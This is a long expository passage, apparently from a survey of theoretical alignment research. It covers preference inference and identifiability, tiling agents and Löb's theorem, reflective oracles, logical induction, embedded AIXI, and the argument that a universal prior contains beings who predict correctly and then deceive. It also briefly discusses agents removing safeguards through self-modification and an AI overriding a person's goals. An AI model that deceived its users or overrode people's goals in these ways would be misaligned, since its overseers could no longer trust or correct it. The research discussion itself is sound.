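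The size of c also matters more than "comparable complexity" suggests. Ten extra bits reduce a program's weight by a factor of about 1,000, so a simplicity prior could strongly favour one of two pairs of nearly equal complexity, and not necessarily the right one.

They also considered measures that count a program's running time as well as its length. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself, so it still scores well. The greedy pair looks slower, because its planner has to check the reward of every action, but they found a way to write it that avoids most of the extra work. Another suggestion was to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

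Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They couldn't prove it because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible pair, and a good definition would probably solve the whole problem. Their main evidence is that a sensible pair must contain a lot of information about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A complete account of a person would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as a bias, and the order of questions can change what they say about their own values.

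This evidence shows that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the person's behaviour, which is complex too. If the brain produces behaviour by applying something like a planner to something like a reward, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain both, and the sensible pair could be about as simple as any other. Physics has a similar problem. A "law" that lists everything that happens fits all the data, and anyone with a short program for the universe could construct it with little extra code, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The comparison isn't exact, because physicists can run an experiment from different starting conditions and watch the same laws operate, but nobody can give Maya a new reward and keep her planner the same. Even if the conjecture is false, the negated pair is about as simple as the true one.

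### What unlimited data settles when the planner is known

Unlimited data shows what a person would do, but what a researcher can infer from it about the person's reward depends on the planner the researcher assumes. *Identifiability* is the standard term for what such data can determine. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of people's preferences identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of choices generated by the model contains enough information to infer a reward that produces the same behaviour as the true one.

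Even if people are perfectly rational, their behaviour doesn't fully determine their reward function. If Maya always takes her favourite food, her choices reveal which food she prefers, but not how strongly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a similar result for someone who is still learning. If all a researcher knows is that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, then in general the behaviour reveals only the preferred action in each situation.

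A person's choices reveal more about their preferences when their mistakes follow a known pattern. Under Boltzmann rationality, the most common model of noisy choice, people choose better options more often, and the odds depend on how much better those options are. If Maya takes the cake 73% of the time, then with a noise level of 1 she values it more than the alternative by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives general limits on the error in the inferred reward under this kind of assumption. But it notes that a perfectly Boltzmann learner would have to know the exact value of every action, which is a strong assumption to make about a person.

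Even then, the data reveals only differences in overall value, which includes future consequences. Maya might take the apple because she likes it better or because she expects the cake to give her toothache. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns when a researcher has to infer a person's reward, patience and beliefs about the effects of each action. With 10 situations and 2 actions, there are 211 unknown numbers, but the behaviour provides only 10 independent probabilities. Researchers can reduce the number of unknowns by assuming values for some of them. In one study, for example, they treated professional tennis players' reward as known and inferred the players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning.

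Observing the same person in different environments also helps. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh separated two kinds of ambiguity. They considered the first superficial, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best. The second comes from seeing the person in too few environments. A researcher who can choose any environments can remove it, and the number needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states on which the reward is defined and ε is the permitted error.

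*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a similar result for agents rewarded for keeping some randomness in their choices. Observing such an agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different levels of patience, determines its reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether two experts' behaviour is enough to identify the reward. It also proves a negative result for environments with exogenous variables (ones the experts' actions don't affect), which are common in practice.

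*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible given infinite data from expert demonstrations or from comparisons between courses of action. It also examines when the remaining ambiguity matters, since ambiguity between two rewards makes no difference if both always lead a machine to the same decisions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to agents whose preference for earlier rewards doesn't follow the standard exponential formula. In its framework, no algorithm can distinguish two rewards that would lead the modelled person to the same policy.

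Each of these results assumes that the researcher knows how rewards produce behaviour. If Maya instead had a planner that favoured worse options by the same formula, a 73% chance of taking the cake would mean the cake was worth 1 less to her than the alternative. Collecting the same kind of data from more environments wouldn't reveal the error, because the reversed planner and the reversed reward together would fit all of it.

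Small errors in the assumed planner are more likely in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, thought that no realistic model of behaviour could be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. So they derived exact conditions on how far a person's behaviour can differ from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. They also cited experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them. More data of the same kind doesn't correct errors that come from a wrong model.

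### Adding assumptions

Researchers can get past the impossibility result by adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that nobody can deduce from observations. People evidently make such assumptions, since they judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree.

An experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues shows how much such assumptions can help in inferring preferences. Simulated agents walked around a small town with vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut stores, and a program inferred their preferences with decent accuracy. It considered only six planners, none of them anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that some ambiguity still remained. In one case the program couldn't determine whether an agent chose very noisily or didn't realize that a nearby doughnut store would tempt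 it off course.

It is not yet known how many assumptions people would have to supply. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) described an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples are enough, such as "the anchoring bias is a bias". An AI that had learned roughly what a preference is could then treat psychology papers and novels as evidence about preferences, rather than just more behaviour to predict. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too tangled in the brain for a few examples to separate them. He thought the anchoring bias, for instance, was formally very close to a preference of taste. The AI would then make large mistakes as soon as it moved beyond its examples, and greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories would be unclear.

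Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone who keeps putting off exercise may approve of a plan that makes them exercise now. If the same preferences and beliefs produce both the action and the approval, the difference must come from bias. This comparison could reduce the number of labels needed, though Martin expected to need some. A researcher would still have to decide whether the action or the approval was biased, since people also approve of things to look good.

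Deciding which behaviour should count also requires assumptions. Christiano's table includes what a person would do after seeing propaganda or a manipulative advertisement. Armstrong and Mindermann considered an AI that can make a person pursue a new goal. The resulting behaviour fits both a rational person who really wants the new goal and an overridden person who still has the original one. Suppose the AI assigns a 1% chance to the new goal being genuine. Overriding the person still has the higher expected reward if the new goal yields more than 100 times as much reward as the original, even if the original goal then comes to nothing.

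### Looking inside the person

The impossibility theorem covers only a person's behaviour. To show what knowing the inner workings of their brain could add, Armstrong and Mindermann imagined Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a full house, which only four tens can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win because her hand is strong. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and think he will win because he is so confident. The two goals are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action.

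If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when she expected to win or to lose. Watching her in other games could settle whether she relies on the cards or on Bob's manner, but everything she did would still fit a negated planner and reward, in which she wants the opposite and acts against what she wants.

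Reading the code works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. A brain has no such labels, so someone with a complete scan of Alice's brain would face the same problem as the diamond maker's programmer.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that behaviour can reveal goals. She proposes measuring how much of the complexity of a person's behaviour a goal can explain, rather than looking for the simplest pair of goal and decision procedure. Roughly, her measure takes the length of the shortest program that would achieve the goal at least as well as the person does, then subtracts the length of a description of the goal and the person's prior beliefs. The goal with the highest score is the best candidate.

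Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's policy takes a million bits to describe. One possible goal, including the beliefs, takes 1,000 bits, and the shortest program that achieves it as well as the person does takes 600,000. That goal scores 599,000, the difference between the two. The goal of behaving exactly as this person does takes about a million bits to describe, so it scores about zero. A reward of 0 for everything also scores badly, because a very short program achieves it just as well. The negative of the person's real goal scores badly too, because almost any program would do better at it than someone trying to achieve the opposite.

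Kosoy's measure therefore excludes all the standard degenerate pairs. It does this by treating success at something difficult as evidence that the person wanted it. Most people would accept this assumption, but it is still normative, and an anti-rational person would violate it. It also gives less guidance about goals that people consistently fail to achieve, such as Maya's wish to eat less sugar.

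Nobody has proved that the measure singles out one goal. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* conjectured that a perfect agent's behaviour determines its goal, apart from small differences that don't matter in the long run. A note added to it says the conjecture is false as stated, but that other versions might be true.

Kosoy also noted that the method can presumably infer the goal exactly only when the person is already an ideal agent, whom no machine could improve on. For anyone else, the inferred goal will be somewhat wrong, and the error could cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more competently. She suggested giving the machine a separate advantage, such as hardware faster than the person's brain, but no one yet knows how large an advantage would make up for the error.

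## Problems that disappear when computation is unlimited

Assuming unlimited computation removes some problems that every real machine would face, so anyone who studies only the problems that remain will miss the others. Those that remain include identifying what represents diamonds in an unreadable model and separating a person's wishes from their mistakes.

### Approving a successor

An AI system that can write software may be able to rewrite itself or design its own replacement. If the diamond maker has a plan for a new version of itself, it has to judge whether that version will keep making diamond and pass the goal on to later versions. This matters for safety because a system might also have a reason to remove its safeguards. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them.

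In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues (2016) concluded that letting an agent modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current goal. Suppose an agent is built to make diamonds. If it judged the future by whatever goal it would have by then, it could switch to a goal that was already satisfied. If it judged by its current goal, it would reject the switch because it would end up with fewer diamonds.

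With unlimited computation, anticipating the consequences of building a successor is too easy, because the agent can simulate the successor exactly. Yudkowsky called this a bad solution because the agent never has to generalize about its successor or reason about it under uncertainty. The simulation also has to fit in the agent's memory, so each generation would have to be smaller than the last. The agent couldn't approve an exact copy of itself, because the copy would plan to simulate its own successor, and the agent would have to simulate that simulation too, and so on without end.

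Yudkowsky thought the main sign of this pitfall was a paper that was too easy to write. His remedy was to require the agent to approve its successor without knowing every action the successor will take, and then to ask why the best current attempts can't meet that requirement. He called such approval Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. People often do something similar. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves against Kasparov, because otherwise they could have beaten him themselves, but they understood the program well enough to expect good moves.

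### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a version of the problem in which agents reason by proof. The rules of the environment are known, and the agent can search for proofs without a time limit. It takes an action only after proving it safe. Its successor will follow the same rule and use the same set of axioms, T.

The agent doesn't know what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will have proved each action safe in T, the theory the agent already relies on for its own decisions. To approve the successor, the agent needs a general rule: if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T includes basic arithmetic, it can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P.

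1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent, within T, to "if T proves L, then P". The trick resembles the one that lets a program print its own code.
2. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P", which is equivalent to L. T can also verify its own proof of L, so it proves "T proves L". Putting these together, T proves P.
3. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
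4. By the starting assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combined with step 3, this means that T proves "if T proves L, then P".
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By step 2, T therefore proves P.

Let P be "this action is safe". The agent can trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it could already prove this itself. If T proved the general rule for every action, it would also prove that every action was safe, including disastrous ones. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle.

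With unlimited computation, the agent no longer needs a successor with less memory than its own. It could trust a successor that used weaker axioms, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable, but each generation would then have to reason with weaker axioms than the last.

Yudkowsky accepted that this difficulty might come from using logical proof and might not affect agents that reason with probabilities. If so, he wanted someone to show how probabilities solve the problem. Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he gave no positive result about successors.

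### Trust based on probability

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to provide one. Their agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it saw its present situation. To see why this matters for self-modification, suppose that someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads.

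An agent that decides after seeing heads will keep its $10. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10), so the agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent would already pay after seeing heads, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

One version of the theory chooses the agent's entire policy at once. Demski and colleagues proved that an agent using this version never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the outcome depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy behaves identically without it and is worth the same. They found this result unsatisfying because a single computation settles every future choice in advance, which leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. This version again omits the requirement that the agent not foresee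 its successor's actions.

Another version chooses one action at a time. The agent knows the rule it will use for later decisions but not which actions it will choose by following that rule. This is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted, but such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or green button on two occasions. Its memory is erased in between, but it knows which occasion it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it believes it probably presses red on the other occasion, it will press red now.

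In results they described as sketches, Demski and colleagues showed that this agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either, but only under several assumptions. One rules out coordination failures like the one with the buttons. Another limits each self-modification to changing a single future response. The most demanding is that the agent must know, or overestimate, how much its best future choice will be worth without knowing what that choice will be. They compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before finding it, and thought it came close to violating the original requirement. The Löbian obstacle is gone, but the agent still needs more foresight than a machine with limited computing power would have.

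### A symbol in place of a solution

A researcher can also preserve the hard part of a problem by naming it and leaving it unsolved. Yudkowsky's example was an agent that can interfere with its own hardware, for instance by taking a drug or dropping an anvil on its head.

AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent, isn't designed for the possibility that its environment could change how it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will choose the action with the highest expected reward at every later step. One of its hypotheses can predict that rewards will stop after an anvil falls on the agent, but the formula can't represent a drug that changes how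 the agent chooses.

Someone might try to repair the formula like this:

value of an action = expected reward received through the sensors + R,

where R is the expected value of all the action's effects on the agent's own workings. This appears to cover everything. But nobody could write the program, even for an infinitely fast computer, because the formula doesn't define how to calculate R. All the difficulty is in that one letter, as it is in the word "best" when someone tells a chess program to play the best move.

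Simulating a successor is a real unbounded solution, but to a version of the problem that leaves out the interesting part, whereas an agent with R in its formula doesn't solve anything. Yudkowsky checks for both failures by asking whether the confusing part of the problem has become any clearer. An undefined symbol does no harm as long as the researcher treats it as a gap. One example is D in the diamond maker's formula, which stands for the amount of diamond in a model.

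### A predictor inside its own world

The anvil problem arises because AIXI is treated as separate from its environment. An *embedded agent* is part of the world it models and is smaller than that world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argued that embedded agents need more than approximations to an ideal like AIXI, because they also face problems of a different kind, a major one being self-reference.

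No ordinary program can learn to predict every string of 0s and 1s that programs can produce. For any program that gives probabilities for the next symbol, a second program can run the same predictor and always print whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor never does better than a coin toss on the resulting string.

Solomonoff induction avoids this problem because no ordinary program can run it. But then no ordinary program can simulate a world that contains a Solomonoff predictor either. The predictor's hypotheses therefore don't include such a world, and the guarantee that the predictor will learn to predict well doesn't apply there.

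Two agents that try to model each other have the same difficulty. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives the example of Alice simulating Bob while he simulates her, which puts Alice in an infinite loop. Alice could leave agents like Bob out of her hypotheses, but then she would give the truth a prior probability of zero, and no evidence could raise it.

Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if they start by giving each other's actual strategies some probability. They end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is hard to find a broad set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who give some probability to every strategy in the set.

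*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why players can't just add the missing strategies. Suppose Alice's best strategy isn't among Bob's hypotheses, so he adds it. This changes his beliefs, which may change his best strategy to one that Alice hasn't considered. If she adds that one, her best strategy may change too. A solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a set of strategies that contains the best responses to itself.

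### Reflective oracles

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano found a way to construct such a fixed point. They used an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle themselves. The questions have the form "Is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than p?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (If a program might run forever without printing anything, the oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1 as it likes.)

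The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always returned yes, the program would always print 0, and if it always returned no, the program would always print 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns each answer with probability one half, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, the only case in which the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

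Two agents can model each other in the same way. Suppose Alice and Bob each show one side of a penny, and Alice wins if the sides match while Bob wins if they differ. Each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to show heads. Neither simulates the other, so there is no infinite loop. If Alice were more likely to show heads, Bob would show tails, so Alice would show tails too, which is a contradiction. Assuming that she is more likely to show tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. The only consistent outcome is that both show heads half the time, which is also the Nash equilibrium of the game.

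Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied reflective oracles to the grain of truth problem in 2016. Leike showed that a Bayesian agent with a reflective oracle can have hypotheses about environments that contain other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and gave a complete solution. Their set of strategies includes every strategy that an ordinary program can follow and the best responses for every reasonable prior over the set. The players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in a known game that repeats forever, and can do so in an unknown game if they explore by Thompson sampling.

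These strategies are *limit computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on the right value, though it doesn't indicate when the answers have settled. Solving the problem therefore doesn't require a device that no program can even approximate.

Kosoy objected that there are many reflective oracles, and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one. Their designers would in effect have to coordinate in advance. For example, Alice and Bob might be driving towards each other, each wanting to choose the same side of the road as the other. One reflective oracle could predict that both will drive on the left, and another that both will drive on the right, and both predictions are self-consistent. If Alice consults the first oracle and Bob the second, Alice drives on the left and Bob on the right, each certain that the other will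 do the same, and they crash.

After a few crashes, they could learn to avoid more, because any program can drive on the left or the right. But the general guarantee covers only strategies that a program with Alice's oracle could follow. In a more complicated game, an agent with a different oracle might use a strategy outside that set. Kosoy's objection therefore doesn't affect encounters with ordinary programs, whose strategies are all in the set. It applies when two independently designed ideal agents meet, which matters because the theory was meant to cover agents of equal power.

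### Facts that an unlimited agent could compute

An agent with unlimited computing power would work out the trillion-trillionth digit of pi and whether perfect play in chess leads to a draw. A real reasoner can often only assign probabilities to the possible answers, even when the correct one follows from what it already knows. This is called *logical uncertainty*, though Demski and colleagues prefer the term computational uncertainty.

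The usual Bayesian theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as the digits of pi. A prior divides probability among the ways the world might be, and the digits of pi are the same in all of them. A perfect Bayesian therefore gives each statement about a digit a probability of 0 or 1 before seeing any evidence.

The standard argument for using probabilities at all also ignores limits on computation. If someone's betting odds break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose them money. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows exactly what the bettor knows, along with all its logical consequences. Such a bookmaker could take money from people just because they are slow at arithmetic.

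In 2016, Garrabrant, Soares and three colleagues proposed a standard that a limited reasoner could meet, called *logical induction*. They treated the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The reasoner revises its prices every day. It meets the standard if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. (An efficient strategy is one whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.)

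They proved that an ordinary program can meet this standard. The program simulates a growing collection of traders and sets prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit. They also proved several consequences for any reasoner that meets the standard:

- Its prices eventually settle, and the final prices obey the laws of probability.
- If an efficient program can list a series of provable statements, the reasoner learns to give them high probabilities, often long before it could find the proofs.
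- If no efficient method can find a pattern in a series, the reasoner learns the right frequencies. For example, if the digits of pi look random to every efficient method, it will give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.
- It learns what its own probabilities are without falling into paradox. Consider a statement that is true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below 50%. The reasoner learns to price such statements very close to 50 cents, much as the reflective oracle tosses a coin.

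The 2016 program is far too slow to use, so it is an unbounded solution to a problem that unlimited computation would otherwise remove. Garrabrant and his colleagues kept the problem intact by defining it with traders whose computing time is limited. The researcher can assume as much computing time as the program needs, but the reasoner only has to avoid being exploited by those traders. This suggests that researchers can study other problems of limited reasoning by building the limits into the task before assuming unlimited computation.

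Logical induction doesn't yet solve the problem of trusting a successor. Its guarantees hold in the long run, and Demski and colleagues note that its early probabilities can be almost anything. This is especially bad for an updateless agent, which relies on its earliest beliefs to decide what it should have committed to. To plan for all its possible future beliefs, the agent also needs probabilities for statements that list those beliefs in full, but these statements are far longer than any it has assigned probabilities to so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with the length of these statements, but other problems remain. According to his mentor profile at MATS, a research training programme, Demski wants to model human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and to ask when one should trust the other.

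### AIXI as part of its universe

The simplest way to embed AIXI is to treat its own actions as more data. Ordinary AIXI predicts only what the environment will send in response to its actions. *Joint AIXI* applies the universal prior to the whole history, so it also predicts its own actions. Researchers generally assumed that this would fail, which is why they developed a version with reflective oracles. Wyeth and Hutter examined the case for this assumption in 2025 and found it weaker than people had thought.

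Wyeth and Hutter proved that joint AIXI's predictor can fail even in an environment that only repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match the last action. However, an adversary has to choose these actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. Wyeth and Hutter also showed that rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would behave well in practice.

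*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025 by a team of mostly Google researchers that included Hutter, goes further by modeling agents whose hypotheses describe entire universes, including the agent itself. The paper proves that such agents can satisfy the grain of truth condition, so they can consistently predict themselves and one another. It gives two ways to do this, one that extends existing work on reflective oracles and one that uses a new device, the *reflective universal inductor*.

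The new device is a predictor that averages over all programs of a certain kind, including programs that consult the predictor. It answers questions about its own predictions, whereas a reflective oracle answers questions about what a particular program will do. It is also closer to Solomonoff induction, because when a program might run forever without printing anything, it leaves out the missing probability, which a reflective oracle can assign arbitrarily.

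The new device has two drawbacks. Agents can consult it only a limited number of times before each action, so they can't plan perfectly over an infinite future. They can only approximate plans that cover a fixed number of steps, though they can extend that number over time. The agents also all have to share the same prior, whereas a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. This strengthens Kosoy's objection, because designers would have to agree on a prior as well as an oracle.

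Embedding also changes what counts as a rational choice. Suppose two copies of an agent play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In classical game theory, defecting is the rational choice because it earns more whatever the other player does. An embedded agent that knows it is playing against a copy treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice. It expects 3 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. The paper shows that the universal prior supports this kind of reasoning in general, because a universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

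The same reasoning can also make AIXI's problem with dogmatic priors worse. An embedded agent may believe not only that the environment would punish an action, but also that choosing the action would be evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy, there are beliefs that would lock an embedded agent into it.

The 2025 paper also disproves a conjecture about Self-AIXI, a 2023 design that predicts its own behaviour and plans one step ahead. Its designers hoped that planning one step beyond its predicted behaviour would gradually add up to long-term planning under any reasonable set of hypotheses. The paper's counterexample uses a Solomonoff prior and works for any fixed number of steps.

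These embedded agents all have enough computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to embeddedness, but they see its unlimited computation as a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that extra reasoning is redundant for an agent with a perfect reflective universal inductor, because its predictions are already exactly Bayesian. Such an agent would have no reason to build a successor that thinks faster.

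## Difficulties that the idealisation may create

Assuming unlimited computation can also create problems that a realistic system would not face. A researcher who mistakes one of these *artefacts* for a hard part of alignment could waste years on it.

The most disputed possible difficulty is that the universal prior may be "malign", as Christiano claimed. He argued that anyone who used it to make important decisions would give some control over those decisions to reasoning beings inside its hypotheses. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts about this claim from 2018 to 2025.

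### How a predictor could contain manipulators

In 2016, Christiano based the argument on a hypothetical case in which people connect a camera to an AI, run Solomonoff induction on the footage, and rely on its predictions for decisions with large economic effects.

1. One program that predicts the footage simulates our universe and reads off what the camera records. It needs some bits for the laws of physics and many more to say where the camera is, because nothing in physics singles out one sensor on one planet.
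2. Other short programs simulate other universes. Christiano expected that a Turing machine (a very simple model of a computer) with only two to four internal states could probably run a universe hospitable to life.
3. A program's weight doesn't depend on how long it runs. A simulated universe therefore has time for intelligent beings to evolve and take control of most of it.
4. The beings may discover that their own physics is simple. They would then know that universal priors give weight to programs that simulate them, and that they can affect other people's predictions by controlling whatever those programs output.
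5. They look for places in other universes where someone is using the prior to make an important decision, and they output the data that person has seen so far. Data can't refute their program while its output is correct.
6. When the decision comes, they output a false prediction that serves their own ends.

A program that predicts correctly and then deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly. As Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), nobody has to write the deception into the program. The program contains only the physics, a starting state and a rule for reading the output, and the beings and their plans arise when it runs.

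Xu also showed how a roundabout program can be the shortest one. He imagined a version of Python in which every letter of a command has to be typed ten times. Python has a command, exec, that runs any text as ordinary code. For almost any task, the shortest program in the new language would therefore be exec, typed the long way, followed by a normal Python program. Nearly every short program would then bypass any safety features of the new language. Christiano worries that simulating another universe could be a similar shortcut.

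### Counting the bits

Whether the beings have any real influence depends on which description is shorter. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Part of the description | Our universe, read at the camera | Beings who know which cameras matter | Beings who mostly guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting state | 300 bits | 250 bits | 250 bits |
| Where to read the output | 500 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
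| The beings decide to take part | none | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| The beings choose this camera | none | 200 bits | 500 bits |
| Total | 800 bits | 560 bits | 860 bits |

The two rows about the beings' choices don't describe code. If only one civilization in 1,000 would take part, that divides the weight by 1,000, which has the same effect as about 10 extra bits.

A 300-bit difference in one row determines whether the beings control the prediction. If they know which cameras matter, they have 2²⁴⁰ times the weight of the honest program and control the prediction almost completely. If they mostly guess, the honest program has 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) times their weight, and they hardly affect the prediction.

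The beings might need fewer bits to pick out the camera because they consider only what feeds into an important decision, whereas the honest program has to distinguish the camera from every star and dust cloud that could have supplied the data instead. Christiano calculated that if one sequence in a quadrillion is worth influencing, the beings save about 50 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a quadrillion.

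The civilizations can also choose their targets by the universal machine each target uses. Theorists usually ignore the fixed number of bits that a change of machine can add, but here those bits decide the outcome. Xu guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion users of the prior would have a machine that made a given civilization's universe especially short to describe. The civilization would gain 20 to 30 bits by concentrating on those users.

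Xu also estimated how many bytes it would take to specify a universe that produces such beings. Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid turn on and off by a simple rule, takes about 4 bytes in the most favourable language. He allowed 8 more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading the output, and rounded the total up to 16. He thought the true figure was between 10 and 1,000 bytes, compared with about a million bytes of observations that would identify the decision.

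These figures suggest that a short program can specify a universe, but not that the beings' program is shorter than the honest one, which has to account for the same million bytes. One reviewer of Xu's post complained that none of the counterarguments in it included an attempt to count how many universes contain would-be manipulators, or how many people use the prior to make decisions. Nobody in the dispute has produced a count that the other side accepts.

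### Whether the beings could do it

Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, argued that the beings couldn't know what to control. In the usual definition, a Turing machine calculates on one tape and writes its output on another. The beings live on the first tape and can't see the second. The instructions for writing output are independent of the physics, and for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine writes a 0. Beings who arranged their stars to spell out a message wouldn't know whether any of it reached the output.

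Christiano replied that the honest program has the same difficulty. Camera footage isn't a natural output of the laws of physics either, so the program needs many extra instructions to extract it. Only a tiny fraction of the possible instructions would read a given camera on Earth. He thought far more would read something a powerful civilization could control, such as the most energetic events in its universe, and the civilization could use many of these channels at once. He admitted that the camera has some advantage, because it exists earlier in history, when less is going on.

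Cohen also suggested an honest competitor, a program that looks directly for data that important decisions depend on, without simulating beings who might later deceive anyone. Christiano expected this program to take more bits, because it would have to describe the universal prior, whereas beings who evolve in a simple universe can work it out for themselves. Cohen thought that evolving such beings would involve just as much overhead, but accepted that reasonable people could have different intuitions about this.

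The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different problem in 2024. The beings live inside a computer program, so they can't simulate anyone who uses the universal prior, which no program can compute. They therefore can't reason about the prior well enough to use their influence over it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour programs that run quickly. A program that simulates whole galaxies before making a prediction is extremely slow, so the beings couldn't influence the method's predictions.

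One commenter replied that manipulating a process doesn't require running a copy of it. For example, an expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will decide whom to trust without creating a copy of that government. The commenter also defended using ideal versions of the beings, since theorists often start with an idealized model and correct it later.

In response, nostalgebraist pointed out that some idealizations get the main result wrong, however small the neglected effect is. For example, air flowing over a wing forms a thin layer next to the surface, and a model that leaves out this layer gives the wrong forces on the wing. Beings with an approximate prior would have to think about users with an even rougher prior, which would contain still rougher versions of the beings, and so on. It isn't clear what this series converges to. The commenter offered as a counterexample a chess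 program that plays well even though it assumes that moves deep in the game are random. Both possibilities remain open because nobody has built a formal model of the beings' situation.

### What the learning guarantee permits

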